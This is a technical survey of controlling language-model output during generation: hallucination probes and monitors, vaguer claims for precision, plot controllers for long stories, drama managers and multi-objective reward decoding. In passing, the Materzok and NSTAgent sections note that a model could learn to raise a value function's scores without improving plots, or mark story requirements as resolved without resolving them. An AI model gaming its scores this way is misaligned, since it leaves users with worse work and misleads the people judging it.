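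The probes were trained on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the main tests were repeated on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first figure in each cell is the AUC, the chance that a wrong item scores higher than a correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. The percentage is the share of wrong items caught when the threshold also flags 10% of the correct ones. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

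| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The mathematics result is surprising because the probes were trained only on entities, and here they had to detect wrong solutions. The linear probe leaves the base model unchanged, but the version with adapters alters it, because adapters are small trainable additions to the model's weights. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a penalty on the KL divergence kept this change very small (0.0046) and still gave an AUC of 0.89.

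A controller can trust a flag less when the model rarely invents entities. If 200 of 1,000 entities are invented, a probe with a 72% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 144 of them and wrongly flags 80 real ones. If only 50 are invented, it catches 36 and wrongly flags 95, so a controller that deleted every flagged entity would remove more real entities than invented ones. Better base models therefore make flags less reliable, unless the probes improve too. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B. The AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the detection rate at 10% false alarms rose only from 69% to 70%.

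Obeso and colleagues also used the probe on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to stop the model as soon as any token's score passed a threshold and answer "I don't know" instead. Without this controller, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which would leave roughly 12 per 100 questions instead of 24. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical. Refusing loses even more correct text in a long answer, where one wrong date would discard a whole page. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) reports that refusing sharply lowers overall scores on long answers.

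### Monitoring Decoding

A controller can also replace the doubtful tokens and carry on. In *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025), the sensor is a larger model from the same family, so that Llama-2-70B, for example, watches Llama-2-7B. After every $m$ new tokens, the controller computes

$$r=\sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s\,\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p_\theta(y_s)}$$

where $p^*$ is the large model's probability for a token, $p_\theta$ is the small model's, and the weights $w_s$ favour earlier tokens slightly. A low $r$ means that the small model is much more confident than the large one. If $r$ falls below a set fraction of the total weight, the controller rejects the tokens and searches for replacements. It tries the small model's most probable tokens (two for each path in the main tests), keeps the paths with the highest scores, and repeats this until it has replaced all $m$ tokens. None of this needs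 training.

Suppose the two models assign these probabilities to the year in the Adams story, treating each year as one token.

| Year | Small model | Large model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1812 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 3.7 |
| 1813 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 7.5 |

Given the small model's two most probable years, 1815 and 1812, the controller selects 1812. If 1813 were added as a third candidate, the controller would select it instead, even though the large model gives 1812 a higher probability. This is because the ratio favours the candidate that the small model most underrates relative to the large model. This may be rare in practice, since accuracy on trivia questions improved with more candidates, up to about six.

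| Base model | Truthful | Informative | Trivia questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.2% → 44.1% | 98.2% → 98.0% | 64.8% → 72.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.6% → 47.1% | 96.5% → 95.3% | 72.4% → 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.5% → 54.7% | 93.3% → 96.8% | 54.0% → 64.6% |

The first two columns come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Informativeness stayed about the same, so the gain in truthfulness didn't come from evasive answers. On Llama-2, each token took 5.7 times as long as in ordinary decoding, compared with 9 to 16 times for methods that draw several complete answers. The main comparison leaves out the large model on its own. Since the controller has to run that model anyway, the model's score would show how much of its knowledge reaches the final output. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when the large model also lacks the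 fact.

### Correcting and retracting claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applies control to whole claims. In its system, built on Gemma-3-12B-IT, one probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. When the estimate passes 0.7, the controller prompts the model in a separate conversation to decide whether to keep, correct or retract the claim. The controller inserts the result into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

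The probes need training but don't change the model, so Prasad and colleagues also retrained the model by reinforcement learning, using two more probes to score its corrections and retractions. At inference, the controller sampled 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and chose among them using scores from the same two probes. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model.

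| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The retrained model invents less to begin with | 10 |
| The model invents less after corrections appear in its answer | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions themselves | 13 |

The first row shows the effect of retraining alone, but retraining also improved the corrections behind the other two rows. The original Gemma with the same monitor and inserted corrections is a fairer test of control during generation. Its reduction was comparable to the 31% that the retrained model achieved when the controller left the corrections out of the text. The controller can therefore deliver about half of the full effect without changing the model's weights.

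The monitor caught 56 of every 100 hallucinations that the retrained model wrote. The model corrected about 12 of these, retracted 20 and mishandled 24. The average number of claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1 when the controller inserted corrections, so some of the 35 points may come from making fewer claims. As in the LiSeCo tests, one grader (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) both labelled the probes' training data and judged the results. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text break down.

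### Detecting an error without fixing it

Using the probe's direction as a steering vector, to push activations from the false side to the true side, would take less computation. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detection Without Correction* on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers to 500 trivia questions and added it just before the answer began, at six strengths covering both directions. This corrected none of the wrong answers in any model.

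The probes detected errors better than chance in the four models with more than a billion parameters, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.73. Even in those models, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector, with AUCs from 0.73 to 0.76.

The zero is somewhat suspect because Roy and colleagues report it for random sampling as well as for always taking the most probable token, and random sampling alone should correct a few wrong answers. They also steered at only one layer and one position at a time, so the result is evidence against the simplest form of steering but provides little evidence about more elaborate forms.

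Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found the same gap in a different way. They gave Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. But pushing the model's activations along the difference between the two groups' averages made it refuse less often and fabricate more. They built a direction that does produce refusals from the output weights of words such as "cannot". It is nearly perpendicular (about 83 degrees) to a detection direction built in the same way.

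Rotating the push by 15 degrees toward the refusal direction helped: the model then refused 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about more plausible inventions, and wrongly refused 1.8% of real questions. For output format, by contrast, a single direction both detected unwanted code markers around JSON and removed them every time. Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle between separately built directions doesn't predict which behaviours can be steered.

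A probe can accurately distinguish true answers from false ones without identifying what causes the errors. It needs only a direction in the model's activations along which the two differ, and that difference may be a side effect of the cause, in which case steering along it won't correct the error. Factual correctness is also harder to control than toxicity, because almost any civil continuation will satisfy a toxicity controller, while a question about a date has only one correct year. If the model assigns equal probability to 20 years, ruling one out leaves 19. A fixed vector is the same for every question, so it can't supply "1812" for one and the capital of Myanmar for the next, though it can produce a refusal, because "I don't know" fits any question.

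*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The experiment used prompts that Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes completes correctly and sometimes doesn't. Copying an activation from a correct run into a wrong run of the same prompt fixed 33% of the answers. Copying one from a correct run of a different prompt fixed only 12.5%, hardly more than the 10.4% fixed by rerunning the prompt. The activation apparently has to carry the specific answer, but the evidence is thin, with 24 to 48 trials per condition.

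Copying in the other direction made as many as 87.5% of correct answers wrong, and Akarlar concludes that a model makes errors easily and has difficulty recovering from them. But the model answered these prompts correctly only about a tenth of the time without any copying, so almost any disturbance might have made the correct answers wrong.

### Resampling, retrieval and retraction

Resampling changes the text directly, so it doesn't depend on finding the right direction in activation space. But like any method that selects among samples, it can't find an answer that the model never gives. When Akarlar tried 22 prompts about fictitious things, 9 of them led to a hallucination in all 20 samples. Agreement between samples is also weak evidence that an answer is correct because, as Huang points out, a model can consistently repeat a widespread misconception. Monitoring Decoding partly avoids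 these problems by using a larger model's knowledge.

Retrieval can supply a fact that no available model knows. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) describes a controller that measures the model's uncertainty from the token probabilities of a first answer and searches only if that uncertainty is high. Answers given without searching were less accurate when uncertainty was higher, which supports using it as the trigger, but the controller won't search when the model is confident and wrong. Huang cites a test on questions about changing facts and false premises, in which search results raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 percentage points. However, a search result can be out of date, and then following it more closely makes the answer worse.

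Retraction is easier than correction because it doesn't require the right answer. In the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, successful retractions outnumbered successful corrections by 20 to 12, although the training had aimed for three corrections to every two retractions. Retraction loses information, however. It also depends on the monitor, and the 44 hallucinations that the monitor missed stayed in the text.

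### Raising precision by saying less

Factuality and informativeness are best treated as two objectives. Suppose a model drafts a short biography of Adams with 20 claims, 14 of them true, and then removes the claims it is least sure of.

| Version | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Without the 6 least certain claims | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| Only the 3 most certain claims | 3 | 3 | 100% |

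The model has learned nothing new, and each cut also removes some true statements. Its confidence estimates are still useful, because removing six claims at random would leave about 70% of the remaining claims true on average. If the user asks for at least 80% of the claims to be true, the middle version is the best of the three. A score based only on the share of true claims would rank the last version highest.

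The same thing happens with whole answers. Huang distinguishes the error rate among answered questions, $R_{\text{sel}}$, from the error rate over all questions:

$$R_{\text{joint}}=C\,R_{\text{sel}}$$

where $C$ is the share of questions answered. A system that answers 80% of questions and gets 70% of those wrong makes errors on 56% of all questions. If it skips half of its answers at random, that figure drops to 28% with no improvement in judgement.

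A score that combines truthfulness and informativeness can rise even when fewer answers are true. Huang cites a test of DoLa, a decoding method that favours tokens whose probability grows between earlier and later layers. DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The combined score rose because the model answered more questions informatively.

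### Asking for 80 percent

*Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the required share of correct claims. To build the training data, Mistral-7B wrote a biography of each of 450 people, GPT-4 split each biography into separate claims, and Mistral rated how likely each claim was to be true. Gong and colleagues removed the least certain claims one at a time until a check against Wikipedia showed that the rest met the target. They then fine-tuned all of Mistral's weights on the resulting 3,302 examples. At inference, the only control is a percentage in the prompt, and nothing checks the claims as the model writes, so control of factuality is open-loop.

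| Requested share correct | No request | Request in the prompt only | Request after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

The figures are the shares of 183 test biographies that met the target. Fine-tuning helped, but a user who asked for 80% still got it less than a fifth of the time. Going by the last column, someone who wants 90% would, oddly, do better to ask for 100%, since a fully correct biography also meets the 90% target. The prompt-only results come from one small, older model, so they don't show that current models would ignore such a request.

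The percentages depend on what Wikipedia covers, because the check counts a true claim as an error if Wikipedia omits it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that unsupported claims were far more common in long answers than claims that the evidence contradicted. Requesting 80% therefore means asking for claims that a particular source can confirm.

The method in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids fine-tuning and loses less information. The model writes a draft, splits it into claims and rates its confidence in each one. For each doubtful claim, it generates a series of vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. It then rewrites the text. For example, if its confidence that someone was born in London is too low, it might write "born in England".

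They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

$$I=1-\frac{\ln(\text{number of people who fit the claim})}{\ln(\text{number of people})}$$

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The claim that someone was born in London therefore scores 0.39 for information, and the claim that they were born in England scores 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

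Across five models, including GPT-5.2, the error rate averaged over different levels of retained information was lower than with deletion, by 21% on biographies and 13% on general questions. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 11,705 claims. Making doubtful claims vaguer raised the share of supported claims from 92.3% to 98.7% and kept 94% of the specific detail, while refusing whole answers kept only 63%.

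Goren and colleagues can also target a requested error rate. They choose the confidence threshold on a set of checked examples so that, with high probability, the error rate on new prompts stays close to the target. The guarantee applies to claims on average, so with a target of 20% errors, a single answer can still be well below 80% correct. Gong and colleagues try to meet the target in every answer, which is harder and partly explains their low success rates.

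Vague wording works only if the user will accept it. If the user asks for the Adams story to include the year the letters resumed, "some years after the election" is not enough. The controller then has to find the year, risk a wrong guess, or leave the requirement unmet.

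## Guiding a story toward plot goals

A story that must end in a reconciliation can meet that requirement by announcing in its last line that two men are friends again. Most readers would be dissatisfied if nothing earlier in the story led to the reconciliation. The quality of a plot depends on how its events connect across the whole text, so a program that only checks whether an event occurs will accept some badly plotted stories.

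| Goal | In the Adams story | A cheap way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| An event | Adams writes to Jefferson | One sentence mentions a letter |
| An order of events | The quarrel comes before the letter | A bare list of dates |
| A pace | The years of silence take up a third of the text | Padding |
| An ending | The two men are reconciled | The last line announces it |
| Consistency | An invented postman keeps the same name | The postman never appears again |

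These goals are also hard to measure early in a story, when one can only predict how it will turn out. In *COS(M+O)S*, Materzok (2025) trained a classifier to tell good plots from bad ones and found that it became more accurate as it was given more of the plot.

Even the order of events takes some interpretation. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) uses two standard terms from literary theory, the fabula for the events in the order they happened and the discourse for the way the text presents them. A story that opens in 1812 and looks back to the election of 1800 has the right fabula, but a sensor that recorded only which event the text mentions first would report an error.

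An early controller avoided these problems by working with topics instead of events. In Lin and Riedl (2021), in *Plug-and-Blend*, the user draws up a sketch, such as sports for the first five lines and science for the next five. A planner gives each topic $c$ a weight $\omega_c$ at each line, highest in the middle of its range, and a classifier then reweights the tokens:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{old}}(x)\prod_c P(c\mid x)^{\omega_c}$$

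The method is the usual reweighting rule with an adjustable exponent for each topic. Larger weights made the topics more distinct but the text less natural. When readers compared a two-topic story with a single-topic one, they picked the two-topic story as the one with a transition 75.1% of the time. One story moves from a basketball player's career to his wife's project and a computer in the living room. The topic changes roughly on schedule, but nothing in the plot causes the change, because the weights depend only on the line number.

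### Keeping a record of the story

To judge whether an event has a cause, a controller needs a record of what has already happened. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes NSTAgent, a system that keeps such a record for stories of up to 100,000 words without retraining the base model. The model first writes a premise and an outline, which stays fixed from then on and gives each chapter a title, a description and a target length. A story of 10,000 words has about 10 chapters, and one of 100,000 words has about 40.

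For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the outline and the record, but none of the earlier text. The record describes each character's current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. It also lists past events that the outline doesn't mention, and future requirements, such as a planted clue or a promised confrontation. The model then works through these steps:

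1. It may reread up to three earlier chapters and run up to five searches, each of which returns up to eight short passages.
2. It submits the chapter. A program counts the words and rejects any draft more than 20% above or below the target, telling the model the actual count.
3. It may correct up to three passages, in this chapter or an earlier one, to fix contradictions.
4. It updates the record.

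The update to the future requirements $F$ after chapter $t$ is

$$F_t=(F_{t-1}\cup \Delta_t^{+})\setminus\Delta_t^{-}$$

where $\Delta_t^{+}$ contains the promises the chapter makes and $\Delta_t^{-}$ those it keeps. If Adams hides an unsent letter in a drawer in chapter 2, the model should add the letter to $F$, and it will appear in every later prompt until a chapter resolves it. In control terms, $F$ is the error, the gap between what the story has promised and what it has delivered.

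Wan and Chen's program enforces chapter length much more strictly than it enforces this list. It rejects any chapter of the wrong length but accepts a final chapter that leaves requirements open. The 100,000-word stories ended with about nine open requirements on average. Some may be deliberate loose ends, or requirements that the model met but didn't mark as met.

### Does the record help?

Wan and Chen had another language model list the contradictions in each story. Such a judge misses more contradictions as the text gets longer. In complete stories from an earlier version of the system, it listed 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, which would make the longer stories look about twice as consistent per word. For the final tests, they therefore counted only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, though the judge compared those words with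 everything before them.

To check the judge, Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in finished stories, some with about 100,000 words between the conflicting statements. The judge reported all of them, but it also reported contradictions in a quarter of the harmless pairs planted for comparison, and it typically listed one planted contradiction under about four headings. The counts below are therefore more useful for comparing methods than as totals.

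The main comparison was with a rolling summary, which the model rewrites after every chapter. Both methods used the same outlines. The figures give the number of contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: summary | NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna: summary | NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
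| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

NSTAgent and the summary method did equally well on short stories by GPT-5.6 Luna. In every other setting, NSTAgent had fewer contradictions, and its lead was largest at 100,000 words. The costs were similar: a 100,000-word story on DeepSeek cost $1.32 with NSTAgent and $1.39 with the summary. At that length, NSTAgent also had slightly higher ratings for writing quality, with 9.20 against 8.96 out of 10 on DeepSeek and 9.24 against 9.06 on Luna. However, no human readers judged the stories, and the judge belongs to the same model family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

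The summary's errors came largely from repeated paraphrase. One story concerned a videotape that harms only people born after 1990, so the plot depended on birth dates. In the summary version, Dr. Vale said in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The summary later gave "approximately 1963", and by chapter 38 her birth date had become 6 February 1963. In NSTAgent's version, the record kept her birth year as 1969 from chapter 28 to chapter 38.

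Wan and Chen also removed parts of the system, using DeepSeek and 20,000-word stories. The first three columns again give errors per 10,000 words.

| Version | All contradictions | Abandoned plot elements | Effects without a cause | Rereads and searches per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.35 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 31.4 |
| Without the record | 9.40 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 52.9 |
| Without rereading, searching or correcting | 9.79 | 0.62 | 0.23 | none |
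| Rolling summary | 10.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 | none |

Without the record, the model looked back far more often but still made more mistakes. Effects without a cause most closely match the unearned ending. Both parts of the system seem to reduce them, but the numbers are small. The figures 0.14 and 0.23 correspond to roughly 15 and 24 cases over 100 stories.

The evidence that listing a story's promises helps the model keep them is mixed. At 100,000 words, NSTAgent abandoned fewer plot elements than the summary method with DeepSeek (0.85 against 1.18), but almost the same number with Luna (1.90 against 1.94). The program could reject any final chapter that leaves requirements open, as it already does for length, but the model might then resolve several of them in one paragraph or mark them as resolved without resolving them.

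The record can also preserve mistakes. In a horror story, Luna introduced a Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and called him Bishop Haldane four chapters later. It entered "Haldane" in the record and used that name for the rest of the book. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the summary version. The system doesn't compare new entries with the earlier text unless the model searches that text, which Luna almost never did. Both models rarely used the correction tool, at most 2.3 times per story on average. Wan and Chen suggest checking each new entry against the chapters it came from.

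### Searching over possible plots

NSTAgent commits to one outline before writing. Materzok's system instead explores many plots and keeps the best one. It represents a story as 32 bullet points and builds a tree of possible continuations. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, proposes what could happen next, and the same model writes the bullet points that follow from each proposal. The main rule for deciding which branch to extend is to take the one with the highest value of

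$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the average score of the plots found along that branch so far, $n$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $N$ is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide, and $c$ sets how much the search favours unexplored branches. Suppose $c$ is 0.1, one branch averages 0.60 after 20 visits, and another averages 0.55 after 2. Their totals are 0.64 and 0.67, so the search extends the second branch, because it knows less about it.

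The scores come from a value function, the classifier mentioned earlier, which estimates the probability that a plot is good. The search doesn't use it until half the plot exists. One of its inputs rewards moderate surprise. If a second language model gave a token a surprisal of $S$ bits, meaning a probability of $2^{-S}$, the token's interest is

$$I=e^{-(S-4)^2/(2\times 0.6^2)}$$

A token with a probability of 1 in 16 has the maximum interest of 1, while one with a probability of 1 in 8 or 1 in 32 has an interest of 0.25. Another input, coherence, is the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of sentences. Neither measures whether one event causes another, so a surprising ending that stays on topic can score well even if earlier events don't lead to it.

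This seems to have happened in a plot that Materzok prints in full. A ship's mate has made a pact with an ancient evil called The Devourer. At the end, a figure in the storm says "Welcome", the darkness lifts, and the mate whispers "Free". Nothing he has done explains his escape. OpenAI's o1 model, acting as a critic, described the resolution as quick but still gave this plot 80 out of 100, compared with 65 for a story written in a single pass.

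Human readers moderately agreed with the value function. Eight of Materzok's acquaintances compared the highest- and lowest-scoring finished plots for four prompts, and they preferred the higher-scoring one in 20 of 30 judgments (67%). Leaving out one reader who always disagreed raises this to 20 of 26 (77%), but that reader's judgments are also evidence. Independent random choices would produce 20 or more out of 30 about 5% of the time, and these judgments weren't independent, since the same people judged the same four pairs. Both plots in each pair also came from the search, so the test doesn't show whether people prefer plots produced by search to ordinary ones.

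The only judges in that comparison were language models. o1 rated the searched plot higher than the same model's single-pass story on 15 of 18 prompts, and the average difference over all 18 was about 8 points. GPT-4o also rated the searched plots higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Neither judge's ratings differed significantly between the searched plots and single-pass stories from a model with 70 billion parameters.

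Materzok also fine-tuned the model that proposes developments, using those that had led to high scores. This goes beyond control during generation, but the search doesn't depend on it much. The best plots scored 0.638 on average with the original model and 0.646 after two rounds of fine-tuning, though each round used only six prompts, all of them new. Fine-tuning had a clearer effect on speed, reaching a 20% improvement over the first finished plots in about half as many iterations. Saving iterations matters because scores rose only with the logarithm of their number, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last. But fine-tuning also trains the model on the value function's errors, and Materzok warns that the model could learn to raise the scores without improving the plots.

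### When the reader can change the plot

In an interactive story, the player decides what one of the characters does. The author may have planned a confrontation with the villain for the last scene, but the player can kill the villain in the first. *Towards Intelligent Interactive Theatre* (Velissaris and Rivera-Villicana, 2019) calls this conflict between the player's freedom and the author's intentions the boundary problem. A drama manager, also called an experience manager, is a program that tries to resolve the conflict while the story is running.

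A drama manager is a closed-loop controller that steers a story toward the author's plan. It monitors the current state of the story world. The player's actions are disturbances that can push the story away from the plan. The manager responds by choosing what happens next, and may accept the player's action, ignore it or replace it with another event.

Clerc, Sallak and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative*, describe this loop formally. The state $w$ is a set of facts, such as "the wolf is alive". Each action or event has a set of preconditions, which must all be in $w$ before it can happen. It then changes the state to

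$$w'=(w\setminus \text{Del})\cup \text{Add}$$

where Del contains the facts it removes and Add the facts it creates. Preconditions give some protection against events without causes, because the hunter can't cut the grandmother out of the wolf unless the wolf has swallowed her. The protection is weaker when a language model invents an action during play, since the model also writes that action's preconditions.

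They compared three managers on a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the player is the hunter. In the author's key scene, the hunter kills the wolf while one of its victims is still inside it. A player who kills the wolf too early skips that scene and may leave the story with no way to continue. The first manager accepts familiar actions and generates new ones when the player asks for something unexpected. The second allows only actions from the script. The third also follows the script, but looks one step ahead and blocks any action that would leave the story stuck. A language model played the hunter in 100 sessions with each manager.

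| Measure | Generates new actions | Script only | Script with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's proposals accepted | 49% | 11% | 19% |
| Steps that were the manager's own events | 33% | 48% | 83% |
| Author's key scene reached | 42% | 61% | not reported |
| Story completed | 41% | 88% | not reported |

Clerc and colleagues leave out the last two figures for the third manager because its rules force both outcomes. Control and freedom conflicted in the first two managers, where the one that accepted more of the player's ideas finished fewer than half as many stories as the other. But more control doesn't always mean less freedom, since the third manager used far more of its own events than the second and still accepted a larger share of the player's proposals.

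The analysis defines a player's freedom and the author's goals so that researchers can measure them, and finds that they conflict in one story with simulated players. This doesn't prove that they must always conflict. The paper also cites earlier work on sessions led by people, in which players tended to feel freer when the story had more structure. The measure of freedom is crude, because a manager could score 100% by accepting trivial requests, such as looking at a tree, even if nothing the player did affected the story.

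Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues tested more flexible managers on the same tale in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026). One generates actions freely, like the first manager above, but when the story gets stuck, it uses tree search to find a sequence of events that makes the goal reachable again. Adding this repair raised the share of completed stories from 52% to 80% and lowered the share of accepted proposals from 44% to 27%.

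Another manager lets the wolf, the grandmother and Little Red Riding Hood act on their own. It accepted 68% of the player's proposals, the most of any manager in that study, and also had the highest score for control, because the other characters' actions came in addition to the player's. But it followed the author's plan poorly, scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for free generation without repair. That score is somewhat harsh, since every event invented during play lowers it, even if the event suits the story.

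### True dates and invented dialogue

Historical fiction also has to agree with the real past, and none of these systems checks that it does. In the Adams story, the date of Adams's first letter, 1 January 1812, has to be true. The writer has to invent what Adams says at breakfast, because nobody recorded it. If the story invents a postman, Samuel Hale, to carry the letters, his name and age have to stay the same once the story has stated them.

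A typical factuality score is the share of a draft's claims that a source supports. Three drafts, each with 10 historical claims, would score as follows.

| Draft | Historical claims that are true | Invented statements | Contradictions about Hale | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 0 | 25% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 10 | 30 | 3 | 25% |

The user wants Draft A, but B, which has three false claims and hardly any story, scores higher. A controller that raised this score would gradually turn the story into an encyclopedia entry. The score also can't distinguish A from C, because no source mentions Hale under any name.

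A consistency check would catch the errors in C but not those in B. A story that dates the first letter to 1815 throughout is consistent even though the year is wrong, and a record like NSTAgent's would help preserve the error.

Dialogue needs its own rules, because characters can lie or be mistaken. When Wan and Chen trained a small model to use their system, they told the judge of consistency not to count quoted lies, disputed testimony or dreams as contradictions. A true statement can also be an error in dialogue. For example, Adams and Jefferson both died on 4 July 1826, but Adams could not know this in a scene set in 1812. The right test is whether the speaker could know or believe what he says, which is one reason to record each character's knowledge.

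A controller for this story therefore needs separate measures. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring individual attributes of narratives in general rather than using a single quality score, and Materzok suggests adding historical accuracy as a constraint for period pieces. The controller must also decide which test applies to each statement. Even in invented dialogue, some facts should be accurate. If Adams says that he left Washington eleven years ago, his line is invented but the number should be right. If the controller classifies a false date as an invention, it may store and repeat it. If it classifies Hale as a historical claim, it will try to delete him, and the probes for invented names described earlier would probably flag him at every appearance. One could enter the verified dates in the record before writing begins and prevent the model from changing them, but none of these studies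 tried that.

Plot goals can also conflict with the historical record. Adams and Jefferson never met again after 1801 and made peace by letter, so the obvious reconciliation scene, with both men in a room, would be inaccurate. A check for effects without causes would also require the story to explain why Adams finally wrote. Rush encouraged him to, but the user has ruled out mentioning Rush. An invented go-between would satisfy that check, the ban on Rush's name and the consistency check. Only a comparison with history could catch the error, and only if the controller treated the go-between, unlike Hale, as a historical claim.

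## Choosing continuations by several reward scores

A controller that measures accuracy and drama separately still has to choose between continuations when the two scores rank them differently. Suppose it has three possible endings for the Adams story and two reward models, each scoring a finished text from 0 to 1.

| Ending | Accuracy | Drama |
|---|---|---|
| A: lists the dates of the letters and stops | 1 | 0 |
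| B: the two men embrace in Adams's study | 0 | 1 |
| C: Adams hesitates over his first letter, but some details are wrong | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The scores are invented. No ending beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. Most controllers combine the scores into a weighted sum, and C never has the highest sum, whatever the weights.

### Selecting one block at a time

In blockwise selection, the base model writes several short continuations of the same text. For each continuation, one value function per objective predicts the finished text's score on that objective. The controller keeps one continuation, and the model continues from it. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 candidates of 16 tokens each. To produce a 256-token answer, the base model therefore writes 4,096 tokens, and the controller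 discards 3,840 of them.

They train the value functions much as Yang and Klein trained their predictor. The function $V_g$ for objective $g$ minimizes

$$\sum_t\big(V_g(y_{\le t})-r_g(y)\big)^2$$

where $r_g(y)$ is the reward that the full text $y$ received and $y_{\le t}$ is its first $t$ tokens. $V_g$ therefore estimates the average reward of texts that begin this way, if the base model finishes them without control.

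One-token blocks are slow because the controller has to score every candidate at every token. When a block is as long as the answer, the method is the same as writing several answers and keeping the best. Shorter blocks make better use of the samples, because the controller can follow a good opening from one candidate with a good second sentence from another. Son and colleagues found that four candidates per 16-token block gave better results than 16 whole answers. Very short blocks make it harder for the value function to tell the candidates apart, though, and on one dataset blocks of 16 or 32 tokens worked best.

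The number of candidates can also vary from block to block. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) kept the total fixed but divided it unevenly, for example generating 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates for four blocks instead of 3 for each. Generating more candidates for the early blocks worked better than an even split, which worked better than generating more for the late blocks. On school mathematics, GPT-4.1 judged Mistral-7B's answers with more early candidates better than its uncontrolled answers 77% of the time, compared with 54% for the best of 30 whole answers. These tests used one reward at a time. The paper also notes that a late plot twist may matter more than the opening, and the same could be true of a reconciliation in the last paragraph.

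### Where the weighted rule comes from

Let $p(z)$ be the base model's probability of writing block $z$, and let $V_w(z)=\sum_g w_gV_g(z)$ be the weighted value, with weights that add up to 1. The controller looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that raise the weighted value without moving far from the base model:

$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\sum_z\pi(z)V_w(z)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts against the KL divergence. Since the divergence is the sum of $\pi(z)\ln(\pi(z)/p(z))$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

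$$\sum_z\pi(z)\ln\frac{p(z)\,e^{\lambda V_w(z)}}{\pi(z)}$$

Now let $Z=\sum_z p(z)e^{\lambda V_w(z)}$ and $q(z)=p(z)e^{\lambda V_w(z)}/Z$. The numbers $q(z)$ add up to 1, so $q$ is a probability distribution, and the expression equals $\ln Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=q$. The best probabilities are therefore

$$\pi(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{\lambda V_w(z)}}{Z}.$$

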